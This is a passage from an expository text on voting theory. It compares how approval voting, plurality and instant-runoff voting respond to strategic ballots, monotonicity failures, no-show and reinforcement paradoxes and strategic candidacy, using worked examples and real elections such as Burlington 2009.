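As an example of the third row, suppose a voter ranks *a, b, c, d*. Every other voter likes either *a* and *b* equally or *c* and *d* equally, and dislikes the other two. Before she votes, *a* and *b* are therefore tied, as are *c* and *d*, but she does not know which pair is ahead. Her best ballot may be to approve *a* and *c*, which elects *a* if the first pair leads and *c* rather than *d* if the second pair leads. This ballot is dishonest because it approves *c* but not *b*, which she prefers to *c*. Such a ballot is worthwhile only in an unusual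 electorate.

If all voters have only two levels, approval voting also elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. A voter who approves both *x* and *y*, or neither, is indifferent between them, so

approvals(x) − approvals(y) = voters who prefer *x* to *y* − voters who prefer *y* to *x*.

The option with the most approvals therefore cannot lose a two-way vote. Plurality can still elect an option that would lose one. Suppose one voter likes only *a*, ten like only *b*, and ten like *a* and *c* equally. Eleven of the 21 voters like *a*, but if two of the last ten vote for *c* and the other eight vote for *a*, then *b* beats *a* by ten votes to nine.

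Brams and Fishburn think it reasonable to expect many voters to have two or three levels of preference when there are few candidates. With three levels, though, the guarantee is only that the voter's ballot will not contradict her ranking, and she still has to decide whether to approve her middle option. Adding rounds of voting weakens even that guarantee. Merrill and Nagel (1987), in *The effect of approval balloting on strategic voting under alternative decision rules*, find that some features of multistage procedures encourage departures from honest approval, including ballots that are dishonest in the strict sense.

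### Where should a voter stop approving?

The calculation is simpler than under IRV. An approval for *x* moves it one vote up against every rival at once. Let p(xy) be the chance that this vote decides between *x* and *y*, and let *u* be the voter's utilities as before. If ties among three options are rare enough to ignore, adding *x* to her ballot is worth

Σ p(xy) · [u(x) − u(y)],

summed over all rivals *y*, and she should approve *x* if the sum is positive. A voter who has no idea which options are close can treat all the probabilities as equal. The sum is then positive exactly when *x* is better than the average option on her ballot.

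A voter who has seen a poll can do better, because some ties are much more likely than others. Roger Myerson and Robert Weber developed the theory for large electorates in 1993. They looked for equilibria, in which each vote is a best response to the ties that the votes as a whole make likely. Laslier regards the move to large electorates as a breakthrough. In the older theory, almost any result with a clear winner was an equilibrium, because no single voter could change it.

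*The Leader Rule* (Laslier, 2009) models an election in which each approval has a small, independent chance of going unrecorded, so no lead is completely safe. As the electorate grows, a trailing option becomes far more likely to tie with the leader than with any other option. A voter's best strategy, called the leader rule, is then to approve every option they prefer to the expected winner, and to approve the expected winner too if they prefer it to the expected runner-up. The rule requires only a guess about which two options will come first and second, and it never produces a dishonest ballot, even with four or more options.

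It also favours the Condorcet winner. Suppose the vote is in equilibrium, so that voters correctly expect *x* to finish first and *y* second. The voters who approve *x* are those who prefer it to *y*, and the voters who approve *y* are those who prefer it to *x*. Since *x* has more approvals, it would beat *y* in a two-way vote. Any third option *z* gets its approvals from the voters who prefer it to *x*, and there are fewer of them than voters who approve *y*. So *x* would beat *z* as well, which makes it the Condorcet winner.

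In the library town this works quickly. Suppose the first poll shows only first choices, with L ahead of S.

| Expected first and second | L | M | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, S | 53 | 61 | 47 |
| M, L | 39 | 61 | 33 |

The voters respond to the first poll by choosing M, and after a second poll they choose it again with the same order of finish. The library would have won under IRV if everyone had voted honestly.

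The result depends on where the uncertainty comes from. *Condorcet Consistency of Approval Voting* studies a model in which the number of voters is random, and gives an example where an option that more than half of the voters rank first loses in equilibrium. Laslier points out that uncertainty about turnout would make the errors in different options' totals correlated, whereas the errors in his own model are independent. Voters also may not reach an equilibrium. Laslier cites an example from Brams and Fishburn in which the result keeps cycling under repeated polling, even though a Condorcet winner exists.

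### Two reforms against the status quo

Approval voting works worst when a majority wants change but disagrees about which change. Suppose 100 voters choose among two reforms, R₁ and R₂, and the status quo, Q.

| Voters | Preferences |
|---|---|
| 31 | R₁, R₂, Q |
| 27 | R₂, R₁, Q |
| 42 | Q only |

Plurality keeps the status quo, Q, which has 42 votes. IRV eliminates R₂, transfers its 27 ballots to R₁, and adopts R₁ by 58 to 42. No coalition can improve on this result by voting differently. R₂'s supporters cannot eliminate R₁ in the first round by themselves, and Q would lose a final round against either reform.

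Under approval voting, the result depends on what each reform camp does with its second choice.

| | R₂'s camp approves both | R₂'s camp approves only R₂ |
|---|---|---|
| **R₁'s camp approves both** | R₁ and R₂ tie with 58 | R₂ wins, 58 to Q's 42 |
| **R₁'s camp approves only R₁** | R₁ wins, 58 to Q's 42 | Q wins, 42 to R₁'s 31 |

If everybody shares, one voter can break the tie by withholding her second approval, so each camp has a reason to withhold. Neither wants to share while the other withholds, but both do worst if neither shares. Game theorists call this Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve.

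Each reform starts with 58 approvals and can lose 15 of them and still beat Q. Q wins outright only if at least 17 voters in each camp withhold approval from the other camp's reform. Under IRV, Q would also win if 17 voters in R₂'s camp left R₁ off their ballots, since R₁ would then reach only 41 votes. But they have no strategic reason to leave it off, because their second choices count only after R₂ has been eliminated.

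Polls can help the reformers or hurt them. The next table shows how everyone votes under the leader rule for different expectations.

| Expected first and second | R₁ | R₂ | Q | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R₁, Q | 58 | 27 | 42 | R₁ wins |
| R₂, Q | 31 | 58 | 42 | R₂ wins |
| R₁, R₂ | 31 | 27 | 42 | Q wins |
| Q, R₁ | 58 | 58 | 42 | R₁ and R₂ tie |

If everyone expects one reform to lead and Q to come second, supporters of the other reform approve both reforms, and the expected leader wins. R₂ can win this way even though R₁ would beat it by 31 to 27. This does not contradict Laslier's result, because he assumes that nobody is indifferent between two options, and Q's 42 supporters are indifferent between R₁ and R₂. If a poll instead shows the two reforms in front, each camp approves only its own reform and Q wins. If a poll shows Q in front, both camps go back to approving both reforms,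 and the next poll shows the reforms in front again.

*One Person Many Votes* (2008) models divided majorities in which voters want the same thing but have different information about which option will deliver it. Approval voting then gives the result they would reach by pooling their information and coordinating, while plurality and two-round voting may not. This still holds if some of them have opposed preferences, as long as their share is not too large. The result may therefore not apply to the example above, where every reformer belongs to one of two opposed camps.

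### The Burr dilemma

*The Burr dilemma in approval voting* (Nagel, 2007) names a strategic problem after Aaron Burr, who tied with Thomas Jefferson in the American presidential election of 1800. Two candidates who appeal to the same voters both gain if those voters approve both of them. But if all of those voters do so, the two candidates tie, so each has an incentive to ask some supporters to approve only one candidate. Each may then retaliate until most of the group casts single votes, which can let a third candidate win and, at the limit, turns approval voting into plurality voting.

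In the first four presidential elections, members of the Electoral College each cast two equal votes. The candidate with the most votes became president and the runner-up vice president. In 1800, the Republicans wanted Jefferson to be president, but every Republican elector voted for both Jefferson and Burr. *Talents for Low Intrigue* (Dickerson) gives the result as 73 votes each. The House of Representatives took 36 ballots to choose Jefferson, on 17 February 1801. Nagel blames the tie more on the tension in the voting rule than on miscalculation. The Twelfth Amendment later changed the system.

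The case is limited evidence about approval voting, because the electors were filling two offices and could approve no more than two candidates. The outcome also falls in the corner of the table where both camps share, so it shows the temptation to withhold but not a majority losing because of it. Smith and Smith, who favour range voting, in which voters score each option, make this last point in their reply. They accept Nagel's argument in principle and think the 1986 Portuguese election could have gone wrong in this way under approval voting. But they object that Nagel overlooks the reasons IRV gives voters to desert their favourites. They name three elections, in France, Peru and Chile, that they think IRV would have spoiled, and concede that so few cases prove little.

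### How often can a coalition change the result?

To compare approval voting with IRV directly, Green-Armytage had to choose one honest approval ballot for each voter. He assumes that each voter approves every candidate who gives her more than her average utility. A coalition can then elect *c* in place of the honest winner *w* if *c* wins when everyone who prefers *c* to *w* approves only *c*.

He applied this test, and equivalent ones for the seven other rules, to three sources of voter preferences. The first was the American National Election Studies, whose respondents rated politicians from 0 to 100 in presidential election years from 1968 to 2008. The second was a spatial model that gives voters and candidates random positions on one or more issues and assumes that voters prefer the nearest candidate. The third was a model in which every ranking was equally likely.

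*Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules* (Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman, 2015) extended the comparison to 54 rules with three candidates. Its main source was the Politbarometer, a German survey in which people rate politicians. The study built 126,637 artificial elections from 610 of these surveys. Its definition of an honest approval ballot is the same, except that voters also approve a candidate of exactly average utility. The table gives the share of elections in which a coalition could change the result. The rows based on random models use 99 voters.

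| Source of preferences | Candidates | Approval | Plurality | IRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American survey | 3 | 57.8% | 28.9% | 3.1% |
| American survey | 6 | 88.2% | 69.6% | 22.1% |
| Four issues | 3 | 47.2% | 21.2% | 3.1% |
| One issue | 3 | 54.9% | 28.2% | 17.1% |
| One issue | 6 | 96.1% | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| All rankings equally likely | 3 | 98.6% | 95.1% | 16.0% |
| German survey | 3 | 28.1% | 22.5% | 2.0% |

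In every row, IRV has the lowest rate of the three rules and approval voting has the highest. IRV's advantage shrinks when opinion runs along a single line, where centre squeeze is common. Green-Armytage and colleagues consider that model unrealistic for candidates but reasonable for some policy options, such as how much to spend on a project.

The voting methods also differ in how voters can manipulate them. In the American survey with three candidates, voters could change an approval result just by withdrawing support from the winner in 49.5% of elections, and just by adding support for a challenger in 21.9%. Withdrawing support achieves nothing under plurality or IRV. Approving only the challenger was enough in nearly all manipulable approval elections. Under IRV, it is equally simple to rank the challenger first and the winner under honest voting last, but this worked in only about 60%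 of manipulable elections. Many of the others probably required a push-over vote.

Whether approval ranks behind plurality depends on how an honest vote is defined. If an honest voter approved only her favourite, the honest winner and the coalition's best ballot would be the same as under plurality. Approval's rate would then fall to plurality's, as long as no voter ranks two options level. In the library town, the number of plans that honest voters approve determines whether a coalition can change the result, even though preferences stay the same. If everyone approves one plan, the 61 voters who prefer M to L can overturn L's win. If everyone approves two, no coalition can change the result, because M would still have 61 approvals to L's 53 even if all of L's supporters stopped approving M.

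Approving above-average options is a reasonable convention, but it is no more honest than using another cutoff. It is also the best strategy for a voter who doesn't know which options are in a close race. The simulations therefore start from this uninformed strategy and test whether informed groups could do better.

The gap between approval and plurality is considerably smaller in the German survey than in the earlier American figures. One reason may be that Green-Armytage and colleagues kept respondents who gave two politicians the same rating, whereas the American figures exclude them. Such a respondent sorts three candidates into at most two levels of preference, so she has a single best ballot under approval voting.

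If groups could coordinate perfectly, the choice between these rules would matter less. Green-Armytage proves that when a Condorcet winner exists, all three rules have a set of ballots that no coalition can upset, and every such set elects that winner. No such set exists when majorities are circular. The rates in the table measure how often a coalition can upset honest ballots, as defined.

### Do strategic approval ballots distort less?

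Defenders of approval voting can answer that its manipulations are mild. A reformer who approves only R₁ hides her preference for R₂ over the status quo without reversing it. Under IRV, a sports hall supporter who ranks the mixed centre first reverses her true preference, which an approval voter never needs to do with three options. Brams and Fishburn's results support this reply, as does the leader rule, under which informed voting can help a Condorcet winner.

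The reply is right about individual ballots, but ballots that look honest can still produce a bad result. When both reform camps withhold, all 100 ballots are honest by Brams and Fishburn's definition, yet the status quo wins although 58 voters prefer either reform to it. In the library town, by contrast, three reversed rankings under IRV would have given the majority the plan it preferred. Withholding also hides information, because the reformers' ballots don't show that 58 people would accept R₁.

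Green-Armytage and colleagues found that, when everyone votes honestly, approval voting chose the candidate with the highest total utility in 95.4% of elections in the German data, compared with 94.5% for IRV and 90.3% for plurality. They caution that such figures are harder to trust for a rule that groups can often manipulate.

The better rule depends on how the majority is divided. IRV works best when the majority is split between two similar reforms, because it combines their supporters' votes without either camp having to take a risk. Approval voting is better suited to a compromise between two rival proposals, because second choices count from the start.

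In the 1970 Senate election in New York, the conservative James Buckley won under plurality with 39% of the vote, against 37% for Richard Ottinger and 24% for Charles Goodell, both more liberal. On those votes, IRV would have eliminated Goodell first. Brams and Fishburn cite an estimate that Goodell would have won under approval voting with about 59%, ahead of Buckley and Ottinger at about 55% each. On that estimate, Ottinger's supporters could have made Goodell lose by withholding approval from him, but Ottinger would still have been roughly tied with Buckley.

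## Can extra support make an option lose, and can voters exploit it?

Under IRV, an option can lose because more voters rank it first, whereas an extra vote under plurality or an extra approval under approval voting never hurts the option that receives it. This is called a monotonicity failure, and it takes two forms. In an upward failure, some voters move the winner up their ballots without reordering the other options, and the winner then loses. In a downward failure, some voters move a losing option down without reordering the others, and that option then wins.

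### Six more votes for the library

In the library town, the library (L) has 39 first choices, the sports hall (S) 33 and the mixed centre (M) 28. Suppose six of S's supporters come to like the library best and move it from last place to first.

| | L | M | S | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ballots, round 1 | 39 | 28 | 33 | M goes out |
| Original ballots, round 2 | 53 | – | 47 | L wins |
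| Six move L to first, round 1 | 45 | 28 | 27 | S goes out |
| Six move L to first, round 2 | 45 | 55 | – | M wins |

The six ballots came from S, the rival that L could beat. Without them, S is eliminated before M, the rival that L cannot beat. L loses this way if six to ten voters switch to it from S. With five, S and M would tie for last place, and with eleven, L would tie with M in the final round.

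The same figures, read in reverse, give an example of a push-over vote. Suppose the lower half of the table shows the honest count, so six voters truly rank L first, S second and M third, and M wins. If those six put S first, M is eliminated instead of S, and L beats S by 53 to 47. Two of the six would have been enough to change the result. This is a downward failure, because L wins after losing first choices. Every upward failure can be reversed into a downward one in this way, and *Closeness Matters* (Miller, 2012) treats the two as the same phenomenon.

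The six sports hall supporters could also have changed the original result by staying at home. The sports hall would then have had 27 ballots and been eliminated first, and the mixed centre would have beaten the library by 55 to 39. All six prefer the mixed centre to the library, so they did worse by voting honestly than by not voting. This is called a no-show paradox, and it means that a successful turnout drive can harm the people who run it. Suppose 39 voters support the library and 28 support the mixed centre. If the sports hall has 27 supporters, the mixed centre wins. If it has 29 to 38, the library wins, which is the result sports hall supporters like least. The sports hall wins only if it has at least 40.

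### Why elimination causes it

Within a single round, an extra first choice can only help an option. But taking that ballot from a rival can change which rival is eliminated, and therefore which opponent the option faces next. Plurality has only one round. Moving the winner up a ballot either adds a vote to its total or leaves the total unchanged, and no other option gains, so the winner stays ahead. The same is true of an extra approval for the winner in approval voting.

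John H. Smith proved in 1973 that this contrast holds generally. A rule that awards points for each place on the ballot and elects the option with the most points is monotone, provided that a higher place never earns fewer points than a lower one, but a rule that uses such points to eliminate options one after another is not, whatever the points are. Changing the score used to eliminate options therefore cannot fix the problem. The two-round system has the same problem.

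### The exact conditions with three options

Dominique Lepelley and two co-authors worked out in 1996 when a three-option profile allows a monotonicity failure, and Miller restates their conditions more simply. Let *X* be the IRV winner, *Y* the losing finalist and *Z* the option eliminated first, with *x*, *y* and *z* first choices among *n* voters. Everyone ranks all three options, and there are no ties. An upward failure is possible if and only if

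- z > n/4, and
- *Z* would beat *X* in a two-way vote.

To put *Y* in last place instead of *Z*, *X* must take more than y − z first choices from *Y*. It must also stay below half of the votes, or it wins at once. Both can happen only if

n/2 − x > y − z.

Replacing *x* with n − y − z gives y + z − n/2 > y − z, which simplifies to z > n/4.

*Z* must then beat *X* in the new last round. If enough of *Y*'s supporters rank *X* second, all the ballots that move can come from them. Those ballots already counted for *X* against *Z*, so *Z* keeps its majority. If too few rank *X* second, all of their ballots move, and every ballot left with *Y* ranks *Z* second. *Y* has just fallen level with *Z*, so about *z* ballots transfer to *Z*. This gives *Z* about 2*z*, which is more than half.

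A downward failure, in which *Y* wins by losing support, has three conditions:

- x < n/3
- more than x − z voters rank *Y, Z, X*
- fewer than n/2 − x voters rank *X, Z, Y*

*Y*'s supporters have to give *Z* enough first choices to lift it above *X* while keeping *Y* above *X*, and *Y* then has to beat *Z* in the last round.

The three options must therefore be fairly close. An upward failure requires each to have between a quarter and a half of the first choices, and a downward failure requires the weakest to have more than a sixth. Neither can happen when two options are strong and the third is minor.

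If the options lie on a line and nobody ranks the middle one last, as in the original library town, Miller's conditions become even simpler. An upward failure is possible exactly when the middle option is eliminated first with more than a quarter of the first choices, and a downward failure is impossible. A push-over vote can still work. In an earlier version of the town, with first choices of L 37, M 32 and S 31, two of L's supporters elected L by ranking S first. This doesn't count as a downward failure, because they had to reverse their order of M and S as well as lower L.

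IRV's protection against vote-splitting does not prevent monotonicity failures either. Take the two reforms from the discussion of approval voting, with 31 first choices for R₁, 27 for R₂ and 42 for the status quo. Suppose this time that all status quo supporters prefer R₂ to R₁. As before, R₂ is eliminated and R₁ beats the status quo by 58 to 42. If R₁'s campaign then converts 16 status quo supporters, R₁ leads with 47 first choices to R₂'s 27, and the status quo is eliminated with 26. Those 26 votes transfer to R₂, which beats R₁ by 53 to 47.

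### How often does it happen?

Estimates of how often monotonicity can fail range from under 1% to about half of all elections. Lepelley and his co-authors assumed that every possible division of voters among the six rankings of three candidates is equally likely, and found that 4.51% of large elections allow an upward failure and 1.97% a downward one. Miller generated three sets of 256,000 random profiles that differed in how close the elections were. Upward failures appeared as soon as the weakest candidate passed 25% of the first choices, and became more common as the three candidates' shares became more equal.

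Joseph Ornstein and Robert Norman (2014) gave voters positions on two issues and let three candidates adjust their own positions in response to hypothetical polls. Nagel (2013) reports in *Comments on Ornstein and Norman* that the rate of upward failure they found depended on how voters' opinions were distributed and how long the candidates kept adjusting. The table compares these figures with those from the 182 American elections without a majority winner that Graham-Squire and McCune collected.

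| Elections | Share with an upward failure |
|---|---|
| All divisions of voters equally likely | 4.5% |
| Miller, weakest candidate just above 25% | 10–15% |
| Miller, nearly a three-way tie | about 45% |
| Ornstein and Norman, all simulated elections | 0.7–51% |
| Ornstein and Norman, competitive elections only | 15–51% |
| American ranked-choice elections | 1.6% |

The American figure comes from the same three elections that had a spoiler: Burlington in 2009, Minneapolis in 2021 and Alaska in August 2022. Graham-Squire and McCune also found two downward failures, in the Minneapolis race and a 2020 San Francisco Board of Supervisors race, and one no-show paradox, in Alaska. *Monotonicity Anomalies in Scottish Local Government Elections* (McCune and Graham-Squire, 2023) adds a 2022 Oakland school board race, which had both an upward and a downward failure. These counts are also minimums,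 because the search programs can miss failures.

The Scottish ballots give a similar impression, but they provide little evidence about IRV itself. McCune and Graham-Squire found some anomaly in 62 of 1,079 local elections, but only 30 of the 1,079 filled a single seat. The others used the multi-seat version of the rule, which has an anomaly that IRV lacks, where a candidate who would win if there were one seat loses when there are more.

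Monotonicity failures are rarer in real elections than in simulations mostly because few real elections are close three-way contests. Miller shows this with 2,642 constituency results from English general elections between 1992 and 2010, using surveys to estimate voters' second choices. Only 1% to 2% of the results allowed a failure, but one party had a majority in 60% of the constituencies, and the third party had less than a quarter of the vote in 95%. Among the few constituencies where all three parties were very close, about half or more allowed a failure, much as in the simulations.

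An American study that McCune and Graham-Squire cite found one monotonicity failure, Burlington's, in 135 elections. That is 0.7% of all the elections, 2.7% of the 37 that went beyond the first round, and 7.7% of the 13 that were competitive among three candidates. None of these percentages is precise, because each is based on a single failure. Miller adds that close three-way races may be more common under IRV than under plurality, which the English elections used, because IRV gives third candidates less reason to stay out and their supporters less reason to desert them.

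### Burlington, 2009

Burlington's mayoral race had five candidates, and the last three remaining were Wright (Republican), Kiss (Progressive) and Montroll (Democrat). The table shows where their ballots would have gone next.

| Ballots held by | Total | Kiss next | Montroll next | Wright next | Nobody next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wright | 3,297 | 495 | 1,513 | – | 1,289 |
| Kiss | 2,982 | – | 2,043 | 371 | 568 |
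| Montroll | 2,554 | 1,332 | – | 767 | 455 |

Montroll, the Condorcet winner, was eliminated with 28.9% of the ballots, and Kiss then beat Wright. The race therefore met both of Miller's conditions for an upward failure.

Graham-Squire and McCune give an example in which extra support makes Kiss lose. If 450 people who listed only Wright, and 300 who ranked Wright first and Kiss second, had put Kiss first instead, Kiss would have risen to 3,732 ballots and Wright would have fallen to 2,547, seven fewer than Montroll. Wright would then have been eliminated, and Montroll would have beaten Kiss by 4,067 to 3,927.

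The result depends on which voters are chosen, because so many ballots were partial. The 300 who already ranked Kiss second would have supported him against Montroll anyway, but each of the other 450 gives him a new vote in the last round. If all 750 had been voters who listed only Wright, Kiss would have won by 4,227 to 4,067. Miller's conditions assume complete rankings, so they are only a guide to elections like this one.

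The 1,513 voters who ranked Wright first and Montroll second had the strongest complaint, since they got their last choice. Staying home would not have helped them. Putting Wright in last place would have required 744 of them to stay home, and without their votes Montroll would have lost the final round to Kiss by 3,477 to 3,323. If 372 of them had instead ranked Montroll first, Wright would have been eliminated and Montroll would have won. Their problem was the early elimination of a compromise candidate, which they could have prevented by ranking him higher, without relying on a paradox.

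According to Miller, local activists studied the ballots, found the monotonicity failure and caused enough controversy that the city replaced IRV with a plurality vote followed by a separate runoff. He notes that this system has the same defect but "hides it better", because voters in the first round do not record their later choices. By 2023 Burlington was holding ranked-choice elections again, and they appear in the data for *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (Fox and Bruyns, 2025).

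### When two districts agree and the town does not

A related anomaly arises when an electorate is split into parts. Suppose a river divides the library town, with 39 voters to the east and 61 to the west, and the voters have the same preferences as in the original town.

| | L | M | S | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | 10 | 11 | 18 | L goes out, M beats S by 21 to 18 |
| West | 29 | 17 | 15 | S goes out, M beats L by 32 to 29 |
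| Whole town | 39 | 28 | 33 | M goes out, L beats S by 53 to 47 |

The mixed centre wins on each side of the river when the two sides are counted separately, but the library wins when they are counted together. In each separate count, one of the mixed centre's rivals is eliminated and the mixed centre receives that rival's ballots. In the combined count, the mixed centre is eliminated before either rival. This is a reinforcement paradox, which cannot happen under plurality or approval voting because an option with the highest total in each district also has the highest total overall.

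McCune and Wilson (2025), in *Instant Runoff Voting and the Reinforcement Paradox*, looked for elections whose ballots can be divided into two groups that would each elect the same candidate, even though that candidate lost the actual election. They found this paradox far more often than monotonicity failures, in 19 of 132 real elections with three candidates, and in 103 of 416 when they included larger elections reduced to the last three candidates. The paradox can occur even when the third candidate is weak, as in a 2023 Minneapolis council race where that candidate had only 3.6% of the first choices.

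These rates allow any division of the ballots, even an artificial one, and few losing candidates could show that the two parts match real groups of voters. When McCune and Wilson required the division to follow precinct boundaries, the paradox appeared in 9 of 304 elections. One was the 2022 Oakland school board race, in which Nick Resnick won in the two northernmost precincts and in the rest of the district but lost the election overall. Earlier simulations drew two electorates at random, without searching for a suitable division, and produced the paradox in only about 0.02% of cases.

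The paradox gives voters no new way to gain by misreporting their preferences, but it affects how officials count the votes. They cannot work out the IRV winner from each precinct's winner. Every precinct has to send its full rankings to a central count, whereas under plurality it needs to report only one total per option.

### Can voters exploit a monotonicity failure?

Voters who want to exploit an upward failure can do better with a compromise vote. In the library town, a compromise vote for the mixed centre needs only three of S's supporters, while exploiting the upward failure needs six, and the compromise cannot fail because too many of them join in. Nagel observes the same of upward failures in general and considers such manoeuvres harmless, because they elect the Condorcet winner if there is one.

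A push-over vote is harder to replace with a simpler ballot, and it can remove a Condorcet winner. In the version of the town where L starts with 45 first choices, M with 28 and S with 27, the mixed centre (M) wins if everyone votes honestly, and it would beat either rival head-to-head. L wins instead if between two and eight of its supporters rank S first. If ten do, the sports hall (S) wins, which 39 of L's 45 supporters like least. Nagel says that IRV at least never elects an option that would lose to every other, even when voters exploit a downward failure. That is true of the ballots as cast, but on the voters' true preferences the sports hall would lose to both rivals, and it still wins when ten L supporters switch.

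In San Francisco's 2020 race, a push-over would have worked only if between 798 and 802 voters had taken part. With three candidates left, Engardio had 14,119 ballots, Melgar 11,652 and Nguyen 10,855. Nguyen was eliminated, and Melgar then beat Engardio. Engardio would have narrowly beaten Nguyen, so Engardio's supporters had a reason to keep Nguyen in the race by switching their votes to Nguyen. At least 798 of them would have had to switch to put Nguyen ahead of Melgar. But each switch would also have moved a vote from Engardio to Nguyen in the last round, and 803 switches would have produced a tie.

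Whether overshooting would hurt a voter depends on that voter's second choice. Of Engardio's supporters, 3,316 ranked Nguyen second and would have preferred a Nguyen win to the actual result, while 5,237 ranked Melgar second and would have seen a Nguyen win as the worst outcome. The range of vote changes that would have worked was wider in Minneapolis in 2021, where between 80 and 112 of Arab's supporters could have elected Arab by ranking Gordon first.

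An ordinary poll could not detect a chance to exploit a monotonicity failure that exists only within a range of a few votes, and a voter would also have to know how many others were trying to exploit it. *What is wrong with IRV?* concludes that monotonicity failures, though not rare, are hard to predict and risky to exploit, which would explain why there is so little evidence of their effect on results. Graham-Squire and McCune call trying to engineer such a failure "an absurd strategy".

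None of these studies documents a deliberate push-over in a public election. Ballots alone could hardly prove one, since a push-over vote for Nguyen looks the same as an honest one. But a campaign would have to tell hundreds of supporters to vote for an opponent, which would be hard to keep secret. Voters do not seem to react even to simpler opportunities. Graham-Squire and McCune saw no meaningful change in how supporters of the two Republicans voted in Alaska's November 2022 election, three months after an election in which compromise voting would have changed the result.

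### Does the failure matter if nobody exploits it?

Fox and Bruyns argue that strategy is the wrong concern. Voters change their minds during a campaign because of debates, endorsements and scandals, and an honest change can cause a monotonicity failure as easily as a strategic one. In Alaska, Peltola could have lost if 6,000 people who listed only Palin had decided in the last week that they liked Peltola best. In some other election, a candidate may already have won because she lost supporters shortly before the vote. Nobody would know, because ballots record only voters' preferences on the day.

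Miller describes how a recount could expose such a failure. Suppose the first count in a city gives the Progressive 45%, the Republican 28% and the Democrat 27%, and the Progressive wins the last round. A recount then finds that 2% of the vote was credited to the Republican but belonged to the Progressive. The Republican now goes out first, and the Democrat wins on the Republican's transfers. Officials would have to announce that the Progressive had lost because the recount found more votes for that candidate.

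IRV's defenders reply that every voting rule has some defect. FairVote's *Monotonicity and IRV* treats monotonicity as much less important than two guarantees that IRV provides and some of its rivals do not: an option that a majority ranks first wins, and ranking a later choice never harms an earlier one. Nagel accuses critics of a "failure-to-compare fallacy", since plurality has spoilers and approval voting has the Burr dilemma. Graham-Squire and McCune add that monotonicity failures are rare and are offensive only in hindsight.

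As with spoilers, a low average rate is a poor guide to a close contest among three options. Nagel's better answer is that, with three options, an upward failure can occur only if IRV has failed to elect a Condorcet winner or no Condorcet winner exists. Someone who already faults IRV for the loss of the mixed centre, or of Montroll, should not count the same election as a second fault. Monotonicity failure adds an objection to how the rule treats support, and people disagree about how much weight that deserves. The political scientist Dan Felsenthal calls the defect "especially intolerable", while Nagel suspects that the strength of this reaction is almost a matter of taste.

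The no-show paradox is harder to dismiss than monotonicity failure, because it penalises people for turning out and voting honestly. *Anomalies of Instant Runoff Voting* calls monotonicity failure a "minor nuisance" and no-show paradoxes "alarms", and *What is wrong with IRV?* argues that no-show paradoxes must happen often enough to justify changing the rules. The American ballots give this argument limited support, since Graham-Squire and McCune found the paradox in only one of 182 elections, although that election filled a seat in Congress.

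Voting rules that avoid these failures can be more vulnerable to other strategies. Fox and Bruyns applied five monotone versions of the Borda count to the ballots of 421 American ranked-choice elections. Depending on the version, a group of voters could have changed the winner with a compromise vote in 10% to 20% of the elections. For IRV they quote Graham-Squire and McCune's figure of 3.8%, which comes from a smaller set of elections, all without a majority winner. IRV should be more vulnerable in those elections than in the full set, so the real difference is probably larger. Under these Borda rules, extra support would never make a proposal lose, but voters would more often gain by ranking a second choice first, which is much easier to discover than a push-over strategy.

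## What changes when the options are proposals instead of candidates?

The theorems about strategic voting apply unchanged to proposals because they concern abstract options and voters' rankings of them. This is true of Gibbard and Satterthwaite's result, the protection of a Super Condorcet Winner and the conditions for a monotonicity failure.

The measured frequencies are less certain to apply to proposals, because most of them come from elections or surveys about politicians. For example, opinion on how much to spend may lie along a single line, and Green-Armytage found IRV easier to manipulate in that case.

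Proposals also differ from candidates in ways that the theorems leave out. Whoever writes a proposal can easily copy, amend or withdraw it, and often votes as well. A proposal can be a deliberate compromise between two others, and it competes with a status quo that needs no sponsor.

### Who controls the list?

Whoever writes the list of options in a referendum can influence the result. *Lessons from international multi-option referendums* (Wagenaar, 2020) surveys more than 100 referendums that offered more than two options, and *Voting beyond vetoing* (Wagenaar, 2021) distinguishes six ways such a ballot can come about. In Switzerland in 2000, for example, parliament answered a citizens' initiative with a counter-proposal. In Uruguay in 1958, two citizens' initiatives competed, and in New Zealand in 1992, experts drew up the options.

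In the library town, the library (L) wins under both IRV and plurality when all three plans are on the ballot. If the sponsor of the sports hall (S) withdraws that plan, the mixed centre (M) wins instead, which the sponsor prefers to the library. The sponsor loses only the plan by withdrawing it, whereas a politician who withdraws gives up a chance of office.

No reasonable rule removes this kind of opportunity. Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton circulated a proof in 1998 and published it as *Strategic Candidacy and Voting Procedures* (2001). Let V(C, P) be the winner from the list *C* when the voters have the profile *P*. They call a rule candidate stable if

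V(C, P) = V(C without a, P) whenever *a* is not the winner.

A voting rule is candidate stable if a loser can never change the result by dropping out. Any candidate-stable rule that always elects an option every voter ranks first must be a dictatorship. The proof starts with profiles in which all voters put the same three options on top. On these profiles, the two conditions force the rule to choose as if it had a single consistent ranking of the options, and Arrow's theorem then implies a dictator. The conditions also imply that the same voter dictates on all other profiles.

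The basic theorem allows a candidate to have any preferences over the possible winners, including a preference for a rival. Such a preference is odd for a politician but normal for a sponsor, who may file a plan only to influence the contest between two others. Dutta and colleagues also cite a 1978 study by Dutta and Pattanaik, which found that people who sponsor options for a vote sometimes do better by not proposing the option they like best.

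Approval voting falls outside the theorem because a voter's ranking does not determine her approvals. If nobody changes her approvals when a losing option withdraws, the winner stays the same, but people probably would change them. When S withdraws, a supporter who had approved only S has a blank ballot unless she now approves M. If all 33 approve M, M overtakes L.

### Copies and decoys

The economist Nicolaus Tideman, who devised the clone test that IRV passes, tried the strategy when he was twelve. He was running for class treasurer against Michelle, so he nominated her best friend, Charlotte, and won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11. Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko (2014) retell the story in *Cloning in Elections* and work out when such a plan can succeed.

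Under plurality, this manipulation can succeed for any losing option that at least one voter ranks first, if a tie for first place counts as a win. Suppose an option has *s* first choices and a rival has *r*, which is more. Splitting the rival into r/s versions, rounded up, can leave each version with no more than *s* votes. In the library town, splitting L and S into two versions each could leave every version with at most 20 first choices, and M would win with 28. The manipulator cannot control which version each voter prefers. But if voters order the versions at random, adding enough of them can bring the probability of success as close to 1 as desired, because few voters will share the same favorite version. Success is never certain, since all the voters might prefer the same one.

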